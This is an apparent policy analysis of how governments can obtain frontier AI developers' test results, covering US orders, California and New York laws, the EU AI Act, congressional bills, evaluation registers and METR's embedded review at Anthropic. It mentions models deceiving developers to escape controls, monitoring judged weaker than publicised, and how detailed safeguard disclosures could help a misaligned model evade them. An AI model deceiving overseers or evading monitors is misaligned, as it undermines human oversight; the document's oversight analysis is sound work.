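The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Developers may ask the government whether a model in development belongs in that category. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". These organisations receive the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get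 the model, although several news reports describe it as coming before public release.

An earlier draft of the executive order had allowed 90 days. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony in May, then called it off after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against the draft overnight. Trump's stated reason was that he did not want to slow the United States in its race with China. Sacks supported the version with the shorter period, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Downsized AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found no other substantive difference between the two texts.

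Thirty days is longer than METR had with Mythos 5.1, but too short to repeat months of a developer's testing. The order provides for access to models but not to the results of that testing. The one passage about sharing assessments has the government giving them to developers "as appropriate". The order's threshold also covers only advanced hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological virus but was mediocre at breaking into networks would not qualify, though CAISI could still test it under a separate agreement.

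The threshold is classified, and the director of the National Security Agency consults other officials before deciding which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes giving the assessment work to federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on developers for money. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that officials could widen or narrow the category of models without telling the public. Agencies completed the framework in August, but it was still unpublished a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

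Two clauses near the end of the order limit how far the government and developers can rely on it. One states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The other states that the order creates no right enforceable against the United States. So although the order calls for confidentiality and limits on use, a developer whose secrets leaked could not sue the government under those provisions. It would need the same promises in a signed agreement or another law.

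### How voluntary is the voluntary framework?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, writes that the controls effectively took the models off the market until Anthropic had worked with the government to strengthen their security. The department had lifted the controls by the start of July.

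Four members of Congress from both parties quickly sent a letter asking for the legal authority for the decision and the technical evaluations behind it, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's actions together amount to a de facto licensing system.

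Critics of the order had already disagreed about whether it was too weak or too coercive. Senator Bernie Sanders called it voluntary and said it did almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute wrote of "the continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". Both had a point, because the order gives officials no right to any test results, but a developer that has watched a competitor's products disappear from sale has a strong reason to offer whatever officials seem to want.

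OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google gave officials its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. The companies may have done this because they feared export controls, but both already had agreements with CAISI and might have done the same anyway.

Threatening export controls is a poor way to get developers to share results. An export control can stop a company from selling a model, but it doesn't specify which results the company must share, so the developer can't know when it has disclosed enough and officials can't show that it has disclosed too little. If a developer shared every result and still faced controls, its competitors might decide to share less.

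The administration has since added softer commitments. Under the White House Accord of September 2026, six companies are due to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

### The duty that President Biden imposed

The United States once required developers to report their own test results. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order based on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. The requirement applied to companies training models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a scale few if any models had then reached. These companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and how they protected those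 weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something harmful.

In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation to collect these reports every quarter, but never finalized it. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was issued.

The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024 had almost no legal force, but they outlasted the binding reporting duty imposed by executive order. The new administration kept the agreements, with adjusted terms, and abolished the duty. A compulsory arrangement therefore does not always last longer than a voluntary one. An executive order binds companies only for as long as a president wants it to, and a company relieved of a reporting duty is unlikely to sue to restore it. Legislators can repeal a statute too,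 but they need a majority to do it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of these risks and the results.

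Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. This requirement covers unreleased models like Model 2. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

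The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A developer can incur a penalty by failing to report, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or not following its own published plan.

Suppose a company runs 100 evaluations, gets five bad results, and tells California that it found no failures. If the five results concerned catastrophic risk, that statement is probably misleading, and the state could fine the company if it found out. But SB 53 requires only a summary and gives the Office of Emergency Services no right to ask for the transcripts or a full list of tests. The office would probably learn of the five results from an employee, whom the law protects from retaliation in some circumstances, or from a later incident.

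The definition of an incident leaves a further gap. It includes a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, but only outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour. This exclusion is reasonable, because otherwise a company would have to file an incident report each time a deception test worked as intended. But it also means that a duty to report incidents does not give the government the results of those tests.

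New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Developers will have to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The reports will go to a new office overseeing developers within the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers.

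Congress could override both laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a federal proposal from the summer of 2026 that would have moved the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. In December 2025, Trump had already ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered harmful to innovation.

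### The European Union's powers

The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these laws in force that clearly gives a regulator both the developer's own results and access to the model. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is a tenth of California's threshold.

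Developers have had these duties since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2, 2025.

Developers of these models must evaluate them and keep technical documentation that includes the results. Under Article 91, the Commission can request this documentation and any further information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. If the answer is insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can require access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

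The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The grounds include refusing access to a model, ignoring a request for information, and supplying an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If the Commission asked for every evaluation result for a model and the developer supplied 95 out of 100, the answer would be incomplete, and the Commission would not have to prove that the developer had lied about any of the 95.

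The Commission must give the legal basis and purpose of its request, and a developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. A developer's duties depend on it placing the model on the European market. It is debatable how far they cover a model that a company uses only internally, outside Europe.

Most developers deal with the Act through its Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives companies that follow it a recognised way to show they comply with the law. Its safety chapter commits them to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, normally before the model goes on the market. The report covers the evaluation results and includes samples of the model's test outputs.

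Under the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers report evaluation results without being asked, so officials don't need to know what to ask for. The UKUSA agreement removed that need in much the same way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Meta must still comply with the EU AI Act, but has to demonstrate its compliance some other way.

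### Three bills in Congress

At the beginning of December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would shift the burden of proof from the state to the developer. Under SB 53, the state must discover that a company withheld something and then seek a fine. A licensing body can refuse to decide until it has the results it wants, and each week of delay would cost the company money. But the regulator would have much less leverage over a model that the company keeps for internal use.

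The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would cover those models too. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. The Commerce Secretary could block a model, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could also make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. The Secretary's emergency power to halt models would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. In the 18 months before the draft, CAISI had changed its name and lost two directors, and the administration had gone from opposing AI oversight to imposing export controls.

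Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Like MONITOR, it relies on independent verification organisations, so a private auditor might see a developer's results before any official did.

Trahan had introduced the original version in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce who would receive incident reports and license the auditors. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, that version gave companies 72 hours to report an incident, but its definition of an incident, like California's, excluded deception during a test designed to elicit it.

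All three proposals will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it passes them first. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers, but Trump could veto anything that passes.

### Subpoenas

Officials who cannot wait for a new law can use investigative powers they already have. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards, among other things. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

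The FTC was using its authority to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. That authority can cover internal test results, for instance if a company told customers that a model was safe when its own evaluations suggested otherwise. A company can ask the agency to narrow a demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and the court can penalize the company for contempt if it defies the order. Destroying the documents to obstruct the investigation is a crime.

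A subpoena is better suited to finding out what went wrong than to keeping a government informed. It covers material relevant to one investigation, and it does not require a company to run new tests. The agency also has to suspect a problem before it knows what to request. Because the FTC may use what it finds to bring a case, a company's lawyers will review every page before handing it over.

More demands are likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists AI companies among the subjects that incoming Democratic committee chairs have promised to investigate. Congressional committees can issue their own subpoenas and publish what they receive, which gives developers another reason to worry about what they write down.

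### The case for voluntary sharing, and the reply

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, set out the case for voluntary sharing in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026). The paper distinguishes sharing, which is continuous and goes in both directions, from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority that a defined event has occurred. A developer might brief an agency on a surprising capability or an early red-team finding before anyone knows how serious it is.

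The forum argues that this kind of candour depends on trust and that its value "erodes quickly" if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive advantage. If joining a discussion could create a legal duty to report, companies would sensibly say less. The forum also thinks legal definitions handle near misses badly. A broad definition gives officials too many trivial reports, while a narrow one excludes early warnings that people could have discussed informally.

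Agreements also have the advantages of speed and flexibility. CAISI was testing unreleased models while Congress was still drafting bills, and NIST says it wrote the new agreements to leave room for rapid changes in AI.

The forum's members would have to obey any new reporting law, so they have an interest in this argument. The forum says its first year of sharing led to concrete improvements in safety and security, but the companies were sharing with one another, and the forum was still exploring how to include governments. That experience is therefore weak evidence of how candid a developer would be with an agency that could restrict its products.

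Schiff replies that competition will defeat good intentions. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, he points to the profit motive and to a collective action problem, in which a company that puts safety first risks falling behind those that do not. His earlier article, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), called for a law that would put independent monitors in every company, not only those that volunteer.

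A company that shares results voluntarily can stop, and it has the most reason to stop when the results are bad. A developer might share every result for two years and then withhold five in the week before an important launch. Under a voluntary agreement, officials could protest if they noticed, but they would have no right to inspect the files or impose a penalty, which are two of the powers in Walsh's hierarchy.

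The two arguments are partly about different information. The argument for the forum is strongest for hunches, early findings and near misses, which a law can hardly define and a nervous company can avoid writing down. It is weaker for completed evaluations, because those results are already in the company's files and a law can require the company to hand them over even if nobody there is willing to talk.

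Compelling disclosure could still discourage companies from running tests that might embarrass them. The EU addresses this by requiring companies to run evaluations as well as report them. A government could combine such a duty with a voluntary channel for early warnings, and the forum describes sharing and reporting as complementary. The channel would work only if a company could use it without automatically creating evidence against itself.

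The table compares the main routes as they stood in early December 2026.

| Legal basis | What officials can get | Developer's own results? | Who can end it | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and UK AISI agreements | Model testing and joint research | If the company chooses | Either side | Loss of cooperation |
| Purchasing condition | Whatever the contract lists | If listed | Either side, under the contract's terms | Lost payment or contract; damages for fraud |
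| US order of June 2026 | Up to 30 days with a model, if offered | Not mentioned | The president; a developer can decline | No penalty in the order |
| US order of 2023 | Reports on training, security and red-team tests | Yes | The president, who revoked it in January 2025 | Penalties under the Defense Production Act |
| California's SB 53 | Risk summaries and incident reports | In summary | State legislature, Congress or courts | Up to $1 million per violation |
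| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety disclosures and incident reports | In summary | State legislature, Congress or courts | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Documents, information and model access | Yes | EU legislators | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FTC subpoena | Existing documents and testimony | If relevant to the investigation | The FTC or a court | Court enforcement, then contempt |

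## Specifying which results must be handed over

A government has to specify which results a developer must hand over, whatever legal basis it chooses. Belfield examined a promise that sixteen companies made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. They said that if details were too sensitive to publish, they would share them with trusted actors, "including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate".

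A developer can keep this promise without sending any unfavorable results. In the example of the 100 evaluations, a manager can decide in good faith that sharing the five bad results would not be appropriate, and an official who disagrees has to argue about results that only the company has seen. A duty to share "relevant" results has the same problem, because the company decides what is relevant after it knows the scores.

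Binding rules can be just as vague. President Biden's reporting order required "information, reports, or records" about the training of powerful models, but Kolt and colleagues pointed out that it did not specify what the reports had to contain.

### How specific company promises are

Many developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies for finding and managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%.

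One criterion was whether the company firmly commits to sharing specified information with other companies and with governments. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 each scored 90%, Amazon 75%, Google DeepMind 50% and OpenAI 10%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 25% or less.

Even a score of 90% can be based on a narrow promise. Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed more than the company's baseline protections, and to share worrying weapons-related capabilities with AI safety institutes. Officials would learn that a model had crossed a threshold, but would have no right to see test results that fell just below it. Google DeepMind listed the kinds of information it would share but named the recipients only as "appropriate government authorities". xAI promised in February 2025 to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, but its August framework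 said only that it "may notify" them.

These scores rate companies' written promises, and a company may do more than it promises, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 despite scoring 10%. Anthropic's score also appears to be based on a policy the company replaced during the study. Still, California can hold a large developer to its own framework, so a company that promises little has few commitments the state can enforce.

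### What silence reveals

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models a salesman who knows several facts about a product. He may withhold facts or describe them vaguely, but he may not lie, and the buyer can tell when he is concealing something. Milgrom proved that the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to the buyer, because the buyer assumes the worst about anything withheld. Milgrom credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

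Suppose ten developers have each tested a model, with danger scores running from 1 for the safest to 10 for the most dangerous, and officials know that all ten have a score. If nobody reports, officials assume the average, 5.5, for every model. The developers with scores of 1 to 5 gain by reporting. Officials then know that the unreported scores are between 6 and 10, an average of 8, so the developers with 6 and 7 report as well. The average among the rest rises to 9, so the developer with 8 reports, and then the one with 9. Only the developer of the most dangerous model hasn't reported, and officials can infer its score.

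Vague reports fail in the same way. In Milgrom's model, a buyer who hears that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard may infer that the product exceeds it by little, if at all. An official who hears only that a model scored below a danger threshold could likewise assume the score was close to the threshold.

All this depends on the buyer knowing that the salesman has information. Milgrom called that assumption extreme and suggested studying a case where the buyer cannot tell how much the salesman knows, but did not pursue the idea. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts even when disclosing it would not hurt the business. One of his answers was that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. Managers therefore disclose news above a certain threshold and withhold the rest.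 An AI developer can withhold bad results in the same way if officials do not know whether it ran a test.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose 30% of models are dangerous, tests are accurate, and developers report good results but hide bad ones. Let q be the chance that a developer ran the test, and assume it is the same for dangerous and safe models. Every dangerous model produces silence, either because the developer never tested it or because it hid the result. A safe model produces silence only if the developer never tested it, and such models make up 0.7 × (1 − q) of the total. The chance that a silent developer's model is dangerous is therefore:

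0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − q)) = 0.3 / (1 − 0.7q)

| Chance that the developer ran the test (q) | Silent cases per 100 models | Dangerous models among them | Chance of danger given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 65 | 30 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 37 | 30 | 81% |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 100% |

Suppose officials restrict a model once they think it more likely than not to be dangerous. A developer with a bad result can avoid the restriction by withholding the result as long as q is below about 57%. Above that, officials will restrict the model whether or not the developer discloses the result.

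The uncertainty also hurts honest developers. At q = 0.9, seven of the 37 silent cases involve safe models that nobody tested, and officials will treat those models as probably dangerous. Those seven developers would benefit if they could prove they had no result to hide.

The formula simplifies real life. If developers mostly tested the models that worried them, more safe models would go untested, so silence would be weaker evidence of danger at the same overall rate of testing. Officials also need a way to act on their suspicion. Milgrom's buyer can buy less, but an agency with only a voluntary agreement may have nothing to withhold.

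### The case for an evaluation register

An evaluation register lists each evaluation before the developer knows its result. Officials can look up whether the developer planned a given test, so they no longer have to estimate q. In the running example, they would see 100 entries and 95 scores, and could ask for the other five without suspecting wrongdoing.

A register may also tempt a developer that expects a bad result to skip the test, because officials return to their original estimate of 30% if the developer enters no test. A register therefore needs a minimum list of tests that every developer must run, so that skipping one is a breach, just as withholding a result is.

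The best evidence of what a register can reveal comes from medicine. A drug company seeking approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must send the agency its study plans before the studies begin, so the FDA knows about trials that never appear in a journal. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of twelve antidepressants with what journals had published about them.

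| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as if positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | Not applicable | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published article would have found 51 trials, and 48 of them (94%) seemed to show that the drug worked. According to the FDA, only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) showed this. The antidepressants also looked 32% more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies and researchers had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* found similar problems across 40 medical conditions.

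The eleven trials that authors presented as positive show why a list of test names is not enough. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* examined 105 trials, including the same 74. It found ten negative trials that were published as positive because the authors left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one. Only the FDA's records revealed this. An AI developer could similarly drop hard tasks or move the pass mark after seeing the scores, so each register entry has to fix the scoring method in advance.

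Trial registration later became much more common. In 2004 a group of leading medical editors announced that they would publish only trials registered beforehand, and registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005. A 2007 law made public registration compulsory for many trials. In a follow-up study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) looked at 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journal articles accurately reported seven of the 15 negative trials, or 47%, compared with 11% of negative trials of the older drugs.

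That is a large improvement, but lawsuits and bad publicity may have caused some of it. Registration also did not stop the practice. Six of the negative trials were never published, and researchers combined two others in a single favourable article, using a different method of handling patients who dropped out. The US government also did not collect more than $5 billion in fines for missing results.

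The FDA sees the whole record because a company cannot sell its drug without the agency's approval. Most officials who deal with AI developers have no such power, so the medical evidence supports a register backed by consequences more strongly than it supports a register alone.

AI testing is also faster and less orderly than a drug trial. One model may go through hundreds of benchmark runs, too many to register by hand, but the testing software could create an entry whenever a run begins. Open-ended probing by experts has no fixed outcome to register, so the entry can instead record who is probing the model, what they are looking for and how long they plan to spend.

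### Reporting on internal deployment

A register of tests does not show officials how a company uses its own models, and internal use has no launch date to serve as a natural deadline for a report. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that neither California's law nor the EU's Code of Practice specifies what developers should disclose about internal use.

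The proposal covers any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core systems, even if the company also sells that model. Its questions cover four subjects: capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Some call for figures that officials could follow over time, such as how long models usually work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. If that share fell from 90% to 40% in three months, an official would know, without reading any of the company's code, that human oversight had weakened.

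Charnock and colleagues would require a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changed significantly. A fixed timetable is easier to enforce, while reports prompted by events are more informative but rely on the company to notice the event. Charnock and colleagues discuss a proposal to define a significant change as one that invalidates the company's existing safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable). The length of each report could then depend on how much the risk had grown, so a company whose risks had barely changed could mostly reaffirm its previous report.

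Other questions let the developer select which results to report. The proposal asks for scores on a few public benchmarks that the developer considers especially relevant to automating AI research. It suggests two, but the developer can choose others, and it will already know its scores. A government should name the benchmarks itself and replace them when they become too easy for new models.

Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how many internal deployments a company has at one time, but gave this a lower priority. Dye's argument suggests that the number matters a great deal, because without it officials cannot tell whether the reports they receive cover every deployment. Companies would need an inventory of their internal models to write these reports anyway, so handing it over would add little work.

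Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their published frameworks create a record that others can later hold against them. But this record helps only if someone finds out what really happened, and Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check.

### A model schedule

A government could attach a schedule like the one below to a contract, an agreement or a regulation. Other deadlines would also work, but each should run from an event that officials can date, such as the start of a test. If a deadline runs from the end of the company's analysis, the company can postpone it by prolonging the analysis.

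| Item | What the developer provides | Trigger and deadline | Summary or raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register entry | Purpose, tasks, scoring method, pass mark and planned date | Before the first run; any change within 24 hours, with reasons | Complete entry |
| Model version | Snapshot identifier, active safeguards and relation to released models | With each register entry, and whenever the tested version changes | Complete description; the model's weights stay with the company |
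| Elicitation effort | Prompts, tools, extra training, number of attempts, and testers' hours and expertise | With each result | Summary, with exact settings for dangerous capabilities |
| Scores and transcripts | Every score, and the transcripts behind it | Scores within 7 days of a run, or 24 hours if they cross a danger threshold; transcripts within 3 days of a request | All scores; transcripts that officials select |
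| Failed and abandoned runs | Partial scores, the point at which the run stopped, and the reason | Within 7 days of stopping | Short note; partial transcripts on request |
| Internal deployment records | List of models in use, their tasks, autonomy, human review, monitoring and incidents | Before wide internal use, after a significant change, and at least every 90 days | Confidential report; selected logs on request |
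| Safety case | The argument that risk is acceptable, with the register number of each supporting test | 14 days before release or wide internal use; within 7 days of evidence that undermines it | Full text for officials; redacted version for the public |

The model version matters because a company could test one version and release a more capable one, or test a version whose refusals hide an ability.

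The entry on elicitation guards against tests that find nothing because the testers didn't try very hard. For biological risks, Kolt and colleagues suggest reporting the testing team's size and skills, with details of any extra training and of the software that lets the model use tools. In their review of company frameworks, Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for explaining how it draws out a model's abilities and gave five other companies zero.

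Abandoning a run is probably the easiest way to hide a bad result. A manager who sees a test going badly can stop it early and blame a software fault. Software faults do happen, so officials cannot treat every abandoned run as a cover-up. But if they have the partial scores, they can check whether the abandoned runs were scoring worse than the completed ones.

The register numbers in the safety case serve a similar purpose. If a company cites 95 tests to show that its model is safe and the register lists 100, officials can ask why it left out the other five. The company has to explain, though it may have a good reason, such as a faulty answer key.

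The schedule also has to set how often the developer tests, or a company could test rarely and still comply. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve frameworks made little or no commitment on testing frequency. The South Korean company Naver was among the more specific, committing to test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold.

### Summaries or raw data

Summaries are quick to read and relatively safe to store, but they give the company another chance to choose what officials see. Milgrom also modelled a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst he has heard. A small agency is in a similar position because it could never read all of a large developer's transcripts. If the company picks the sample, the agency should expect flattering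 transcripts, so the schedule should let officials pick the sample.

Raw transcripts are dangerous to hand over. A transcript of a model planning how to acquire a virus may contain usable instructions, and one from a hacking test may describe unfixed flaws. An agency that collected these transcripts from every developer would become an attractive target for spies.

Handing over results could also expose trade secrets. A competitor could use prompts and training methods to get more out of its own models, and transcripts of tests that use a company's archives may include its code and internal messages. Belfield notes that even forecasts can be sensitive, because the expected dates and computing power of a training run reveal something about release plans and costs. He argues that reporting before training would add little work, because companies already hold the information. Transcripts take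 more work, because staff may have to remove customers' data and passwords before anyone outside can read them.

The risk of disclosure depends on the kind of information as well as the amount. Charnock and colleagues distinguish the training that shapes a model's behaviour from the safeguards that catch it misbehaving. A company can usually describe the training without exposing a specific weakness, but a detailed account of the safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade them. The researchers suggest a high-level public report and a fuller confidential one.

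Kolt and colleagues propose dividing material within government too, so that biosecurity specialists receive the biological results and cybersecurity specialists receive the hacking results. Fewer people would then know any one secret, but no specialist agency would see all the results. The register could fill that gap if one office held all the entries and scores and knew which agency had the details.

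The most hazardous transcripts would probably be safest left on the company's own systems, with officials choosing which to read there. The government would still receive every score, but would not have to store recipes for a virus. However, the company would control the building, the computers and the search tools, so the right to choose would be of little use unless officials could enter the building and search the transcripts.

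## Placing evaluators and auditors inside the company

Someone a government sends into a developer's offices might read only documents the company picked, or might have a staff pass and a login. The most important factor is how much they can open without asking the company.

### Degrees of presence

The most limited form is a document room, a physical or online space where officials chosen by their agency can read the developer's files but not take them away. The developer selects the files. If it leaves out five of its 100 evaluation results, officials will learn of those five only from a register or a stray reference in another document.

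In a periodic review under a confidentiality agreement, outside reviewers can also question the company. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it received the unredacted report, an internal team's draft critique, written answers, and interviews with key employees. For the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that the public version left out, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. Reviewers can follow up on suspicions, but they depend on the company for every file, and the company decides whether to invite them back. Anthropic's safety policy promises only to "work towards a practice of" public outside review, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and the company can rewrite that policy at any time.

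A hired external auditor has a contract and may return year after year. But the company picks and pays the auditor, and a damning report may lose the auditor a customer. The consulting firm Accenture takes in more than $18 billion a quarter, so it hardly needs the work of evaluating Anthropic's models, but it has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to protect. ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026) reports that Accenture was already helping clients adopt Claude when it agreed to the evaluations in September 2026. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

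Resident evaluators employed by the government would work at the company year-round and report to an agency. The draft SAFE AI Act would place them inside American AI companies. The closest current arrangement is a private one that began in October 2026, when Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company laptops and access to internal systems, on terms described below.

| Form of presence | Who pays | Who appoints | What they can open without asking | Who gets the findings |
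|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document room | The agency pays its readers | The agency | Only the files the developer put there | The agency |
| Periodic review | The reviewer or a sponsor | The developer, by invitation | Only the files the developer supplied | The developer first, then the public if the terms allow |
| Hired auditor | The developer | The developer | Whatever the contract lists | The developer's managers or board |
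| Private residents (METR at Anthropic) | METR | Anthropic | Most of what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can open | The public, after any redactions |
| State residents | The state, often through fees on the industry | The state | Whatever the law allows | The agency |

### METR's October review

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* is the best recent test of a periodic review, because METR disclosed how little material it had. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report, without any of the wider access Anthropic announced that month. They called their review relatively lightweight.

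The section METR reviewed argues that, as of July 2026, the risk of Anthropic's models causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to make models behave. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

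The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, METR thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official who read only the public report would therefore have thought too highly of the monitoring, even if every statement in the report was true.

Anthropic deserves some credit for including the unflattering examples in its internal report and letting METR see them. But METR could not tell whether they were typical, because Anthropic's staff had selected them and METR could not search the monitoring records for others.

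### What closer access added

METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. METR's staff had not expected such a large speed-up, which suggests that even specialists who follow a company closely can misjudge it from outside.

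Deeper access came with limits on publication. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the accompanying review, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Thezvi reports that Anthropic removed the analysis of what might slow the acceleration down, and quotes METR as saying that the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its view of the risk. Readers know that evidence is missing, but they cannot judge whether it supports the conclusion. A government could avoid this problem by requiring an unredacted copy for officials cleared to read it.

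The terms for the six resident METR staff are better. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams but excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model design. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

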